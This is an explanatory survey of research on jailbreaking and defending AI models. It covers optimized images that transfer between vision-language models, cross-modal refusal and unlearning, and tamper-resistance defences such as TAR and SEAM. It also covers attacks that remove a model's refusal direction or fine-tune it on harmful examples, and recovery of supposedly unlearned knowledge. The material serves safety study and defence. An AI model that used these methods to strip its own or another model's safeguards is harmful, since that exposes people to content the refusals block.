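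In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) tested optimized images on more than 40 open models and had Claude 3 Opus rate whether the answers were both harmful and helpful. An image always jailbroke the model it was optimized for, usually within 500 steps, and refusal training did not slow the optimization. It had almost no effect on other models, even those with the same image encoder or language model. Optimizing one image against eight models at once took about as many steps as optimizing against one, and the resulting image jailbroke all eight but no models outside the group.

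The attack images transferred only between closely related models. When two models had started from identical weights and one had received extra training data, an image made to attack the first raised the second's harmfulness score from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. An image made to attack eight such related models at once almost always worked on a ninth, unless the ninth had been trained in different stages. A company that hosts a lightly modified open model may therefore be more exposed than one that trained its own.

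Schaeffer and colleagues were careful to say that transferable pictures might still exist, and Cui and colleagues have since made some. They argue that earlier attacks failed because the search fitted the picture too closely to one model and one exact wording of the answer. Their method keeps only patterns that survive random shifts and rotations of the picture, and it aims for the meaning of an answer instead of its exact words. They made one picture on Qwen2-VL-7B and combined it with a change to the wording of each request. The table shows success rates on four other models for requests from AdvBench:

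| Model attacked | Plain request | Text part of the attack | Text and picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-VL-Chat | 1.92% | 10.38% | 71.92% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.00% | 0.38% | 35.77% |
| LLaVA-1.6 | 21.35% | 91.15% | 92.88% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 2.12% | 2.12% | 30.00% |

The text accounts for nearly all of the success on LLaVA-1.6, but the picture made a large difference on the other three models, including GLM, which comes from a different developer than the model used to make the picture. When Cui and colleagues removed the constraints on the picture, the average success rate across the four models fell from 57.64% to 29.86%, only slightly above the rate for the text alone. That agrees with Schaeffer and colleagues' failures and suggests that the search method was the obstacle. Many of the answers were still of limited use. GLM's answers under attack averaged 0.19 on StrongREJECT's scale from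 0 to 1.

Commercial models were more resistant. On small models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the average success rate was 20.00% for plain requests and 32.26% for the attack, on a test set that left out the most harmful requests. Much of this difference could be chance, because the percentages are consistent with as few as 50 requests per model. Cui and colleagues also do not report how well the text part of the attack worked without the picture. *Defense-to-Attack* (2025) reports a larger effect. Picture changes developed on open models succeeded against Google's Gemini about 38% to 53% of the time, depending on the test set, while an ordinary attack succeeded less than 5% of the time.

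These results show that poor transfer is not a sufficient safeguard on its own. It is much less clear how well it still protects the strongest current services. Cui and colleagues found that attacks generally transferred less well to larger models, but larger models also produced better attacks, and open models keep getting larger.

### Refusals learned from text

A text filter cannot read pictures, which would matter less if refusal training in text carried over fully to them. Li and colleagues searched for neurons that cause refusals by replacing the activity of individual neurons with its average on harmless requests and measuring whether refusal became less likely. For text, they found 48 to 130 such neurons per model, fewer than 0.01% of the total. Disabling them lowered the refusal rate by 9 to 33 percentage points on requests like those used to find them. The same search with harmful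 pictures found between zero and nine neurons, and disabling those had no consistent effect.

The four models out of ten that had learned from pictures and text together showed the same pattern, so early fusion has not solved the problem by itself. Models may still be able to recognize harmful pictures. Li and colleagues suggest that this ability is spread over many neurons, so a search for individual ones would miss it.

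Li and colleagues conclude that whether a model refuses depends mainly on the text. *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this. Its researchers attached a blank picture to harmful and harmless requests, and measured a model's ability to tell the two apart separately from its general readiness to refuse. The picture clearly changed that readiness in 17 of 22 model settings, increasing it in ten and reducing it in seven. In Li and colleagues' own results, adding a blank picture raised Qwen3-VL-2B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 85.6% to 95.6% and lowered GLM-4.1V-9B's from 79.2% to 71.8%. The text can still be the main influence, but a refusal rate measured on text alone may be wrong for the same model once a user attaches a picture.

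Models seem to use some of the same internal mechanisms to refuse text and image inputs. *Harnessing Textual Refusal Directions for Multimodal Safety* (2026) takes a steering vector that makes models refuse text requests and applies it when they process images. The models refused more unsafe images without any training on images, but they also refused more safe ones, so the vector does not cleanly separate harmful inputs from harmless ones.

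### Unlearning across text and pictures

Unlearning aims to remove a behaviour or a body of knowledge from a trained model. *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment* (2024) argued that unlearning with text alone was enough to protect vision-language models against harmful pictures, and that covering more kinds of harm mattered more than including pictures.

Balaji and colleagues repeated this on LLaVA, InstructBLIP and IDEFICS and at first got the same result. After unlearning with text, fewer than 5% of attacks with a standard set of typographic pictures succeeded. They then made 90 typographic pictures in more varied styles. With these, 57.7% to 69.2% of the answers contained no refusal phrase, and Meta's Llama Guard 4 classified 16.3% to 39.4% as unsafe. The true success rate is probably between these two measures. Searching for refusal phrases counts gibberish as a success, while people who read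 a sample of answers found that Llama Guard 4 missed 74% of the unsafe ones from models that had undergone unlearning.

Unlearning with pictures carried over less well to text on LLaVA and IDEFICS, which answered 40.3% and 31.9% of harmful text requests without a refusal phrase. The rate for InstructBLIP, which compresses every picture into 32 vectors, fell to 3.1%. Balaji and colleagues propose limiting the training to the parts of a model that most affect both kinds of input. Llama Guard 4 then found no unsafe answers to the varied typographic pictures, but the classifier missed so much that this is weak evidence. LLaVA still answered 47.1% of those pictures without a refusal phrase.

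Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Does Forgetting Transfer Across Modalities?*, found the opposite pattern. They trained models to forget facts about 250 well-known people, places and works, such as where a singer was born. Some questions named the subject, and others showed a picture and asked about "the person in the image". These are Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rates with the method that made it forget most, where lower means more forgetting:

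| Training to forget | Questions in text | Questions with a picture |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.1% | 82.6% |
| With text only | 49.8% | 71.0% |
| With pictures and text | 62.9% | 45.2% |

In Liu and colleagues' study, training on text had little effect when the input was a picture, while training on pictures carried over better to text. The kind of picture probably explains much of the disagreement between the two studies. Balaji and colleagues' pictures contained the written request, so a model that could read them received roughly the words it had learned to refuse. Liu and colleagues replaced a name with a photo, and text training had taught the model nothing about the photo. The two groups also used different models and methods, and one tried to remove harmful behaviour while the other tried to remove facts.

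Neither text nor images are reliably better for training a model to forget. *Quantifying Cross-Modality Memorization in Vision-Language Models* (2025) found that unlearning carries over unequally when a model learned a fact in one form and is trained to forget it in another. *Words Before Pixels* (2026) reports that many picture-based examples are easier to suppress when the training includes a text version, and proposes choosing the form separately for each example. A developer who tests only in the form used for training will tend to overestimate how much the model has forgotten.

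### Reading and transcribing the input

A host can run text recognition on each picture and send the result to its text filter. This catches harmful requests written out in full, provided the program can read whatever the chat model can, including handwriting and unusual layouts. The host must also combine the recognized words with the rest of the message before filtering, because the picture and the prompt might each look harmless alone. In *Text2VLM*'s tests, for example, only the key words were in the picture. Even perfect text recognition would not detect attacks that contain no text, such as NVIDIA's symbols or an optimized pattern.

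Transcribing speech has similar limits if the filter reads the transcript while the chat model receives the original sound. The attack in *When Good Sounds Go Adversarial* targets this arrangement. A stricter host can give the chat model only the transcript. The model then receives text instead of vectors computed from the sound, though an attacker may still be able to induce errors in the transcription program. Users lose whatever the transcript leaves out, such as tone of voice and background sounds. The equivalent for pictures would be to pass on only the recognized words or a written description, which would make many ordinary uses of a vision-language model impossible.

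### Cleaning the input

Optimized patterns can be delicate, so a host may try to destroy them by resizing or re-encoding a file. Qi and colleagues tested a more thorough method called DiffPure, which adds noise to the picture and then uses an image generator to remove it. With an ordinary picture, a classifier flagged 34.8% of answers as toxic. With an attack picture whose pixels could take any value, the share was 66.0% before cleaning and between 31.0% and 33.8% after cleaning at three strengths of noise, so the cleaning removed the attack's effect.

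Cleaning worked less well on a picture with the smallest changes, which gave 53.6% before cleaning and between 37.5% and 49.8% afterwards. Qi and colleagues also warn that an attacker who knows about the cleaning might find a pattern that survives it. Cui and colleagues' method already searches for patterns that survive shifts, rotations and changes of size, so simple resizing is unlikely to stop them. This kind of cleaning also doesn't help against a written request or a picture puzzle, because it is meant to preserve what the picture shows.

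Mathematical certificates for image classifiers typically cover only small changes to a picture, which is not enough to protect a chat model. Qi and colleagues point out that someone trying to get past a chat model's refusals doesn't need to hide the changes and can submit a picture of pure noise. Most certificates also apply to a choice among fixed labels, whereas a chat model can produce any text. Circuit breakers avoid both restrictions, but their reported success on pictures still needs to be tested with a stronger search for attacks.

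### Moderation models that take pictures

A moderation model that receives the same picture as the chat model can judge both what the picture shows and any words in it. Llama Guard 4 works this way. Balaji and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of three people on 175 answers from vision-language models. When it called an answer unsafe, the people agreed 90% of the time, but it caught only 51% of the answers they considered unsafe. It missed a larger share of the unsafe answers from models that had undergone unlearning, which give partial help that is harder to spot. These figures measure how well it judges answers, and it could perform quite differently at stopping harmful pictures before they reach the chat model.

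The arrangement also assumes that an attack on the chat model will not fool the moderation model at the same time. A picture optimized for one model often does nothing to another, which partly supports this assumption. But Schaeffer and colleagues could attack eight models together almost as easily as one. An attacker with the weights of both models could probably search for a picture that makes the chat model comply and that the moderation model doesn't flag. A host can make that harder by keeping the moderation model's weights private and not building it from the same open model as the chat model.

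## Refusal training when the attacker holds the weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can run the model without its filters and try to train away its refusals. Since 2024, researchers have tried to build refusals that survive tampering. Their defences resist some kinds of tampering but not others, and the best-known defence makes models noticeably less capable.

### What changes on download

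Someone who downloads a chat model can leave out any filter that comes with it, just as they can leave out the image checkers bundled with open-weight generators. Such a filter can still prevent accidental misuse, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*. They wrote it for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, the Chinese developer of the GLM models.

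A company that hosts a model can suspend an account that keeps sending harmful requests. Nobody counts or logs requests on a private computer, so an attacker who runs the model there can send the same request a thousand times and keep the best answer.

A developer also cannot withdraw a model after releasing its weights. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*.

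Few users need the skill to remove a model's safeguards themselves, because a capable team can do it once and publish the result for others to download and run. Casper and colleagues count thousands of text models fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. The largest models are a partial exception, because running and modifying them takes expensive hardware.

### Two ways to undo a refusal

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on new examples. Companies use it to adapt a model to a language or a job, often with LoRA, which reduces the computation needed by training a small set of added weights and leaving the rest unchanged. Fine-tuning on examples of compliance with harmful requests makes a model less likely to refuse. A small number of examples is often enough, because the model learned the relevant facts in pretraining and only has to stop declining. Training on harmless data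 can also weaken refusals by accident.

The other method edits the weights directly. Activation steering can suppress refusals by subtracting a refusal direction from the activations while the model runs. Someone with the weights can make the change permanent by editing them so that part of the model no longer responds to that direction. This technique, called abliteration, needs no training and no examples of harmful answers.

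### Training against simulated tampering

Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), introduced by Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, extends adversarial training from inputs to weights. Each round of training has four steps:

1. A program copies the model and fine-tunes the copy on harmful data, as an attacker would.
2. It measures how strongly the attacked copy still prefers refusals to harmful answers.
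3. It works out which change in weights would improve that measure, and applies the change to the original model.
4. It also trains the original on ordinary text, so that the model stays useful.

If $\theta$ is the model's weights and $a(\theta)$ the weights after a simulated attack $a$, the goal is

$$\min_\theta\;\lambda_1\,\mathbb{E}_a\big[L_{\text{TR}}(a(\theta))\big]+\lambda_2\,L_{\text{retain}}(\theta).$$

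The tamper-resistance loss $L_{\text{TR}}$ is high when the attacked copy favours harmful answers. The loss $L_{\text{retain}}$ is high when the model predicts ordinary text badly or its activations on such text drift from their earlier values. The two $\lambda$ values set the balance between these losses. Tracing exactly how every weight affects the whole simulated attack would take too much compute, so TAR treats the attack as a fixed shift in the weights.

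How well the defense works depends heavily on the choice of $L_{\text{TR}}$. In experiments on withholding weapons-related knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues first used a loss meant to make the attacker's examples as hard to learn as possible. This disrupted only the first few steps of an attack, after which the attacker recovered. A loss that made the model's predictions as uncertain as possible held back the simulated attacker throughout the attack.

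TAR's results on refusals were modest. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B in five ways and then tried jailbreak prompts from HarmBench, a standard test set. On average, the prompts succeeded 63.9% of the time with TAR, 72.5% with ordinary refusal training, and 84.8% with circuit breakers, which had done very well in their designers' tests. TAR also reduced the model's score on a ten-point conversation test from 8.1 to 6.3.

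The researchers limited their claim to attackers who fine-tune a model within a reasonable budget, such as 500 steps, and excluded those who rely on jailbreak prompts.

### Making harmful training damage the model

*Self-Destructive Language Models* (Wang, Zhu and Wang, 2025) argues that earlier defences make harmful fine-tuning harder but leave the model able to learn from it. Its method, SEAM, is meant to make harmful training ruin the model's general ability.

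A gradient points in the direction in which a loss rises fastest, and fine-tuning moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_a$ be the gradient of the loss on harmful examples and $g_b$ the gradient on ordinary ones. SEAM trains the model to minimize

$$L_{\text{sd}}(\theta)=\cos\big(g_a(\theta),\,g_b(\theta)\big),$$

which reaches its lowest value, $-1$, when the two gradients point in opposite directions. Imagine a model with two weights, where $g_a$ is $(1,0)$ and $g_b$ is $(-1,0)$. An attacker who reduces the first weight by 0.1 lowers the loss on harmful examples by about 0.1 but raises the loss on ordinary text by the same amount.

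SEAM adds two more terms to the training loss. One makes harmful answers very unlikely before any attack, so an attacker needs more fine-tuning steps and damages the model more in the process. The other trains the model to refuse. Minimizing the cosine exactly would require second derivatives for billions of weights, so Wang and colleagues estimate them by comparing gradients at slightly different weights.

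Wang and colleagues attacked a protected Llama-2-7B by fine-tuning it on 1,000 harmful examples. Gentle fine-tuning did not restore harmful answers. The most aggressive fine-tuning reduced the model's average score on general tests from about 51% to below 30%, close to guessing on some of them. Fine-tuning on harmless tasks worked about as well as it had before the protection was added. Several attacks designed specifically against the defence also failed, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone might find a way to train the model for a specific harmful task while preserving its abilities.

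### Attacks that skip fine-tuning

In May 2026, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, tested both defences without any fine-tuning. They removed the refusal direction from the weights, and separately tried prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's reply. These are the success rates on AdvBench for Llama-3.1-8B:

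| Training | No attack | Prefilling | Refusal direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 5% | 10% | 97% |
| SEAM | 0% | 7% | 96% |
| TAR | 4% | 13% | 62% |

SEAM gave almost no protection against removing the refusal direction, and the model did not self-destruct either. Its score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%. SEAM damages the model when someone moves the weights along the gradient of harmful examples, and this attack never uses that gradient.

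Kuo and colleagues made 96 edited versions of each model and counted a request as answered if any version gave a harmful answer. With that many attempts, a judge's false positives add up. This hardly matters for SEAM, because a single version, chosen beforehand on other requests, succeeded 84% of the time. For TAR, a single version succeeded only 30% of the time, which means that much of TAR's 62% comes from repeated attempts, although an attacker with the weights can easily make that many.

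The figures for TAR are also less certain. Another table in the paper gives 68% for the same test, and the paper gives two different figures for TAR on HarmBench, 33% and 77%. Kuo and colleagues trained their own versions of both defences. Their simulated attacks for TAR lasted 4 to 16 steps, compared with 64 in the original work. Their TAR model scored 47.4% on MMLU, against 68.0% for the unprotected model, so some of its resistance may come from a general loss of ability.

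TAR and SEAM were meant for attackers who can change any weight (access level $X_5$), but their designers trained and tested them mainly against fine-tuning. The designers assumed that an attacker has to teach the model harmful behaviour through further training. This is an interface assumption about the weights, like the assumption behind a text filter that harm arrives as text. Kuo and colleagues argue that pretraining has already taught the model much of what an attacker wants, so the attacker only needs to stop it from refusing.

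Someone with the weights can also use every attack that needs less access, including soft prompts. Casper and colleagues list pruning (deleting weights), quantization (rounding them) and merging two models as other changes to the weights that can weaken safeguards. They found no studies that had tried these as deliberate attacks on tamper-resistant models.

Kuo and colleagues propose a repair called abliteration-resistant tuning (ART). At each training step, ART removes the refusal direction from a copy of the model, at the layer where this does the most to restore harmful answers. It then adjusts the original model so that harmful answers become less likely even in the edited copy. On Gemma-3-1B, a small model, ART reduced the attack's success rate from 93% to 49%. Adding ART to SEAM reduced the rate from 80% to 64%, and adding it to TAR reduced the rate from 76% to 55%.

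On Llama-3.1-8B, ART alone reduced the success rate of removing the refusal direction from 99% to 65% but did nothing against fine-tuning, which still succeeded about 77% of the time. Combining ART with TAR reduced the success rate to 43% for fine-tuning and 67% for removing the refusal direction, so an attacker who chooses the more effective method can still get harmful answers to two-thirds of requests. Used alone, ART also raised the share of harmless instructions that Gemma refused from 0% to 11%.

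### A common test for tampering

Designers usually choose the attacks used to test their own defences, so their results are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues note that designers often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples, but that the best defences last only several hundred fine-tuning steps when other researchers attack them. Even thousands of steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars.

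In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to about eight billion parameters. Five of these were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with added defences. Eight of the nine attacks were kinds of fine-tuning, two of them on harmless data, and the other was an attack on embeddings. A search program tried 40 settings for each combination of model and attack.

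The researchers also limited how much ability a model could lose. They kept the most harmful version that retained at least 90% of the original model's score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. A model that started at 45% could not drop below 40.5%. Without this limit, the search for the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B reduced its score from 59% to 18%. A model with so little ability left may comply with any request, but it would be of little use to an attacker.

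Even with the limit, for every model, at least one attack raised harmfulness above 0.74 on StrongREJECT's scale from 0 to 1. Larger models were no more resistant in a smaller trial. Fine-tuning on 64 harmful examples raised the score to 0.86 for Qwen3-32B and 0.93 for Llama-3-70B-Instruct, compared with 0.83 for the eight-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.

Reporting the highest score from so many trials overstates how strong a typical attack is, though a patient attacker would also keep the best result. None of the nine attacks removed the refusal direction, so some models may be more vulnerable than the test found.

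Of the five defended models, the TAR model improved most, lowering the worst harmfulness score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88. However, it scored about 18% on MMLU-Pro before any attack, compared with about 45% for the undefended model. Most of this loss came from wrong answers, and some came from answers in the wrong format.

Hossain and colleagues then ran their own tests of seven defences on three models, and none withstood the full set of attacks while keeping the model useful. Defences did better against a weakened attack with at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. On Qwen3-8B, a defence called Booster, with tuned settings, reduced harmfulness under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. A company that fine-tunes models for its customers can limit training to 64 steps, but nobody can impose that limit on someone who has downloaded the weights.

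### Fine-tuning services

Some companies offer fine-tuning as a service. A customer uploads training examples, the host trains a private copy of the model on them, and the customer uses the copy through the host's website or programming interface. The customer has more control than someone who can only send inputs, but less than someone who holds the weights. They can change the weights only through the host's training process, using data the host accepts. The host's filters and logs stay in place.

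Without strict checks, a hosted fine-tuning service can be easy to misuse. Wang and colleagues cite a 2023 experiment in which fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples through OpenAI's service undid its refusals for less than $0.20. A host can look for such examples and reject them.

A host cannot predict every effect of training data by inspecting it. Harmless examples can weaken refusals, and an attacker can hide a few harmful examples among many ordinary ones or disguise them so that a filter accepts each one. In TamperBench's weakened attack, data that was 2% harmful raised an undefended Qwen3-8B's score to 0.56, which suggests that a small amount may be enough. SEAM may be more useful on a hosted model than on a downloaded one, because a customer cannot edit the hosted model's weights to remove the refusal direction. When a fifth of the training data was harmful, Wang and colleagues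 measured a harmfulness score of 76.6% for an ordinary Llama-2-7B and 9.5% for one protected by SEAM.

The host can also mix refusals into the customer's data, limit how much the weights change during training, or test the finished model and repair it. Hossain and colleagues point out that many published defences require this control and therefore cannot protect a downloaded model. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes a similar repair for organisations that deploy a model someone else has fine-tuned. It uses the original, safety-trained version to patch the model. The tests cover users who send ordinary requests through a chat or tool interface, not people with access to the weights. This scope is reasonable if the organisation keeps the patched weights on its own servers.

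A fine-tuning service's checks on training data have less effect when the model's weights are public. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the full weights of its Inkling model in July 2026 and also offered the model on its fine-tuning service, Tinker. Anyone whose data Tinker rejected could download Inkling and train it elsewhere. A developer can instead offer the fine-tuning service as a trial before releasing the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest that such a developer may prefer not to restrict the data, to see how people would misuse the model once its weights are public.

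### Training a model for harm before releasing it

Developers who expect attackers to remove a model's refusals can test beforehand how dangerous the model would be without them. OpenAI did this before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, as Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. Its researchers assumed an attacker with strong technical skills, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch.

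The researchers first used reinforcement learning to reward compliance with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model did about as well as before on general tests. They then trained the model to be as capable as possible in biology, with a web browser and specialist data, and separately in hacking, with practice challenges and a command line.

They compared the results with those of o3, an OpenAI model available only as a service, which the company had judged below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it meaningfully helps novices create known biological threats. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's biology tests and did worse on the others. On tests by SecureBio, an outside organisation, it performed about as well as o3 and three to five points better than DeepSeek R1, an open-weight Chinese model.

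Much of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and training the model to use a browser. Hacking skills hardly improved, because the original model had never refused those tests and mostly failed through poor planning and tool use. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any task without hints. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release would add only a little to the risk from existing open models, and OpenAI considered this conclusion when deciding to publish the weights.

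The "worst case" in the paper's title is the worst the team could produce, and Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that more varied data or better tools might have drawn out more ability. They did not give rival open models the same harmful training, which probably made gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison. They also warn against relying only on such comparisons, since a series of releases, each slightly more capable than the last, could reach a dangerous level without any large step. The results are from 2025, when the researchers thought that even small open models might later reach the "High" level.

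There is little evidence that other developers test their models under harmful fine-tuning before release. In March 2026, Casper and colleagues wrote that gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model they knew of whose developer had reported such tests before release. In their November 2026 framework, Tse and colleagues called these tests a necessary step for an open release. Z.AI helped to write the framework, so at least one other major developer now endorses the idea.

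A staged release gives a developer time to find problems while it can still withhold the weights, but the developer still has to test versions without refusals to learn what attackers could make of the model after its release. Tse and colleagues describe how Z.AI gave GLM-5.3 to vetted security partners first, then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. They do not mention harmful fine-tuning. In *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, Thinking Machines commits to robust safety testing and staged releases. It held back the weights of a smaller model, Inkling-Small, until it had finished testing.

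## Removing dangerous knowledge instead of refusing to share it

Because refusal training leaves a model's knowledge in place, some researchers try to remove that knowledge. If a model has never learned how to make a particular toxin, an attacker can't extract the method with any wording, soft prompt or picture, or by editing out the model's refusals. Such a safeguard would not depend on how a request arrives. An attacker could still train the model on the missing facts or supply them in the prompt, and the model might work them out from what it does know.

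The argument holds only if the knowledge is absent, and someone who only types questions cannot easily tell whether the model lacks a fact or has learned not to state it.

### Recovering facts from unlearned models

A simple way to make a trained model unlearn something is gradient ascent, which reverses ordinary training to make the model less likely to produce a chosen text.

Schwinn and colleagues tested whether soft prompts could recover what a model had supposedly forgotten. They took a version of Llama-2-7B that other researchers had trained to forget the Harry Potter books, and asked it 55 questions with short answers. The soft prompts aimed to make the model begin its reply with an agreeable opening that did not contain the answer. The original model answered 34.5% of the questions correctly. The unlearned model answered 3.6% correctly without an attack and 30.9% under the best attack.

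The attack had an advantage in this comparison, because it counted as successful if any of its attempts contained the right answer, while the other two figures come from single answers. The best version also read predictions from the model's intermediate layers. The attack reached 25.5% when it used only the final layer, as a normal program does.

Asking the same question repeatedly worked about as well. When Schwinn and colleagues sampled 100 answers per question from the unlearned model, using a setting that makes answers more random, the model answered 27.8% of the questions correctly at least once. A user of a text-only service could do the same if the host allowed that setting. Combining repeated sampling with soft prompts raised the figure to 38.2%, higher than the original model's score with one answer per question.

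The soft prompts do not seem to have contained the answers. When the researchers trained one on a quarter of the questions and tested it on the rest, it still reached 28.6%.

They also used TOFU, a benchmark of invented facts that a model can know only if someone trains it on them. They taught the facts to Llama 2, then used two methods to make it unlearn 1% of them. After unlearning, the word overlap between its answers and the correct ones, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.28 with one method and 0.26 with the other. Under attack, it rose to between 0.49 and 0.54. Overlap is a loose measure, since an answer can share half its words with the correct one and still get the fact wrong.

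### Dangerous biology under two kinds of attack

Che and colleagues made a broader comparison. They applied eight unlearning methods to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and tested the results on WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that serves as a stand-in for knowledge useful in making weapons. Each question has four options, so random guessing gives 25%. They then attacked the models with five text attacks and six kinds of tampering, which included altered embeddings and activations, deleted weights and fine-tuning. These are results for the original model and five of the methods:

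| Unlearning method | No attack | Best text attack | Best tampering | Conversation test, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70% | 75% | 71% | 7.8 |
| Representation rerouting | 26% | 28% | 66% | 7.6 |
| Erasure of language memory | 24% | 38% | 71% | 7.6 |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% | 6.8 |
| Gradient difference | 25% | 27% | 67% | 1.3 |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% | 1.2 |

Representation rerouting is the training method behind circuit breakers. RMU pushes the model's activations on dangerous text towards a random vector while leaving its activations on ordinary text unchanged.

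To rank the methods, Che and colleagues combined forgetting and loss of ability in one score. If $W$ is accuracy on WMDP-Bio and $U$ a weighted average of three tests of general ability, the score is

$$\frac{(W_{\text{before}}-W_{\text{after}})-(U_{\text{before}}-U_{\text{after}})}{W_{\text{before}}-0.25}.$$

A score of 1 means that the model does no better than guessing on dangerous biology and has lost no general ability. Representation rerouting lowered accuracy on WMDP-Bio by 0.44 and general ability by 0.01. Its score was therefore $0.43/0.45$, or 0.96, the best of the eight.

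A tester with only text attacks would have concluded that representation rerouting had removed the knowledge. The model scored one point above guessing, and the best of five attacks added only two points. Tampering then brought its score to within four points of the original model's. Each text attack had measured how hard it was to find a single phrase that brought the knowledge back for every question, so the attacks' failure was weak evidence that the weights no longer contained it.

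One attack fine-tuned the models on only 64 excerpts about harmless biology, changing the weights in a single step, and still raised accuracy by more than 25 percentage points for six of the eight methods. So few harmless excerpts could hardly have taught the models hundreds of specialist facts, so the attack probably uncovered knowledge they still had. Some of the other attacks trained on papers about dangerous biology, which might have taught the models the answers.

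Some of the recovery may be test-taking skill, though. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) found in *Deep Ignorance* that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP-Bio. An attack could therefore raise a model's score from 26% to 46% by restoring its ability to spot such patterns, without recovering any biology knowledge, but that would not explain a score of 66%.

Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning were enough to undo the methods that kept the model useful, although their settings include runs of up to 50 steps. TAR, which trains against simulated fine-tuning, resisted best. But the TAR model could barely hold a conversation, so its low score on biology is weak evidence of selective forgetting.

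### Using tampering to predict text attacks

Che and colleagues argue that tampering matters even to a company that keeps its weights private, because it can give warning of text attacks that nobody has found yet. They saved each of their models at eight points during unlearning and added a published TAR model, for a total of 65. On 64 of these, the better of two kinds of fine-tuning recovered at least as much accuracy as the best text attack.

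The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, then tried a text attack kept secret from the researchers who built the unlearned models. Fine-tuning worked at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. A developer could therefore use fine-tuning as a cautious estimate of what an unknown text attack might extract. The estimate can be far too high for a particular model, as the gap between 28% and 66% for representation rerouting shows.

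The results of milder tampering correlated more closely with those of text attacks. Models that revealed more knowledge under altered embeddings, altered activations, deleted weights or fine-tuning on unrelated text also tended to reveal more under text attacks. Che and colleagues also used sets of four attacks to predict the worst result from text attacks. Including tampering in the set raised the correlation between predicted and actual results from 0.77 to 0.83. For the secret attack, only the results of deleting weights and fine-tuning on unrelated text still correlated clearly.

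All 65 models came from one base model, and many were successive versions of the same model, so they provide much less evidence than 65 independent models would. The predictions also transferred poorly to a different biology test from the Institute.

These correlations are compatible with Mishra and colleagues' proof that, almost surely, no prompt reproduces a steered model's internal state. The proof concerns exact activations inside one model, while Che and colleagues compared success rates across many models. If a model still contains a fact, both kinds of attack may extract it.

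### Filtering the training data

O'Brien and colleagues tried to prevent language models from learning dangerous knowledge. They built several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and trained on 550 billion tokens of text. For some of the models, they first removed documents related to dangerous biology from the training data.

The filter worked in two stages. A program searched every document for terms taken from 24,453 biology papers and sent any document with at least two of them to a classifier, which decided whether to remove it. Filtering used less than 1% as much computation as training the model. A stricter version skipped the classifier and removed every document the term search caught, about 8% to 9% of the total.

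The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens from papers about dangerous biology. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of this training, more than ten times as many as models with earlier defences added after training could resist. Fine-tuning on ordinary Wikipedia text restored none of the missing knowledge, but it quickly undid circuit breakers. O'Brien and colleagues found no loss of ability on tests of common sense, reading and general knowledge outside biology.

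*Deep Ignorance* controlled for guessing more carefully than Che and colleagues did. It used one version of WMDP-Bio that dropped every question three other models could answer from the options alone. In a second version, the model had to rate each answer without seeing the alternatives, and models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. An attack on activations raised scores on the multiple-choice version but not on the second, which suggests that it improved guessing more than knowledge.

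The unfiltered model scored only about 50% on the standard WMDP-Bio test, so there was less knowledge to remove than in a leading model. None of the models had been trained to follow instructions.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried teaching false biology. They had another model rewrite the papers with errors and mixed the results into the training data. This did not improve on filtering, and it often raised scores on WMDP-Bio. They suspect that even false documents made the models familiar enough with the subject to guess better.

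Filtering training data also seems to work better for removing facts than for preventing harmful behaviour. Models trained without toxic text are sometimes easier to provoke into harmful answers than models trained with it. O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model learns a precise scientific fact from a small number of documents, while it needs no particular knowledge to insult someone or agree to a harmful request. A filtered model would then still need refusal training to prevent such behaviour.

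### Larger models and finer filters

Experiments in 2026 mostly found that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, at least for fairly small models. It might still become less effective for larger models, because they learn more from each example.

In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, because models can learn from fragments. GPT-2, for example, learned some French from phrases scattered through English web pages.

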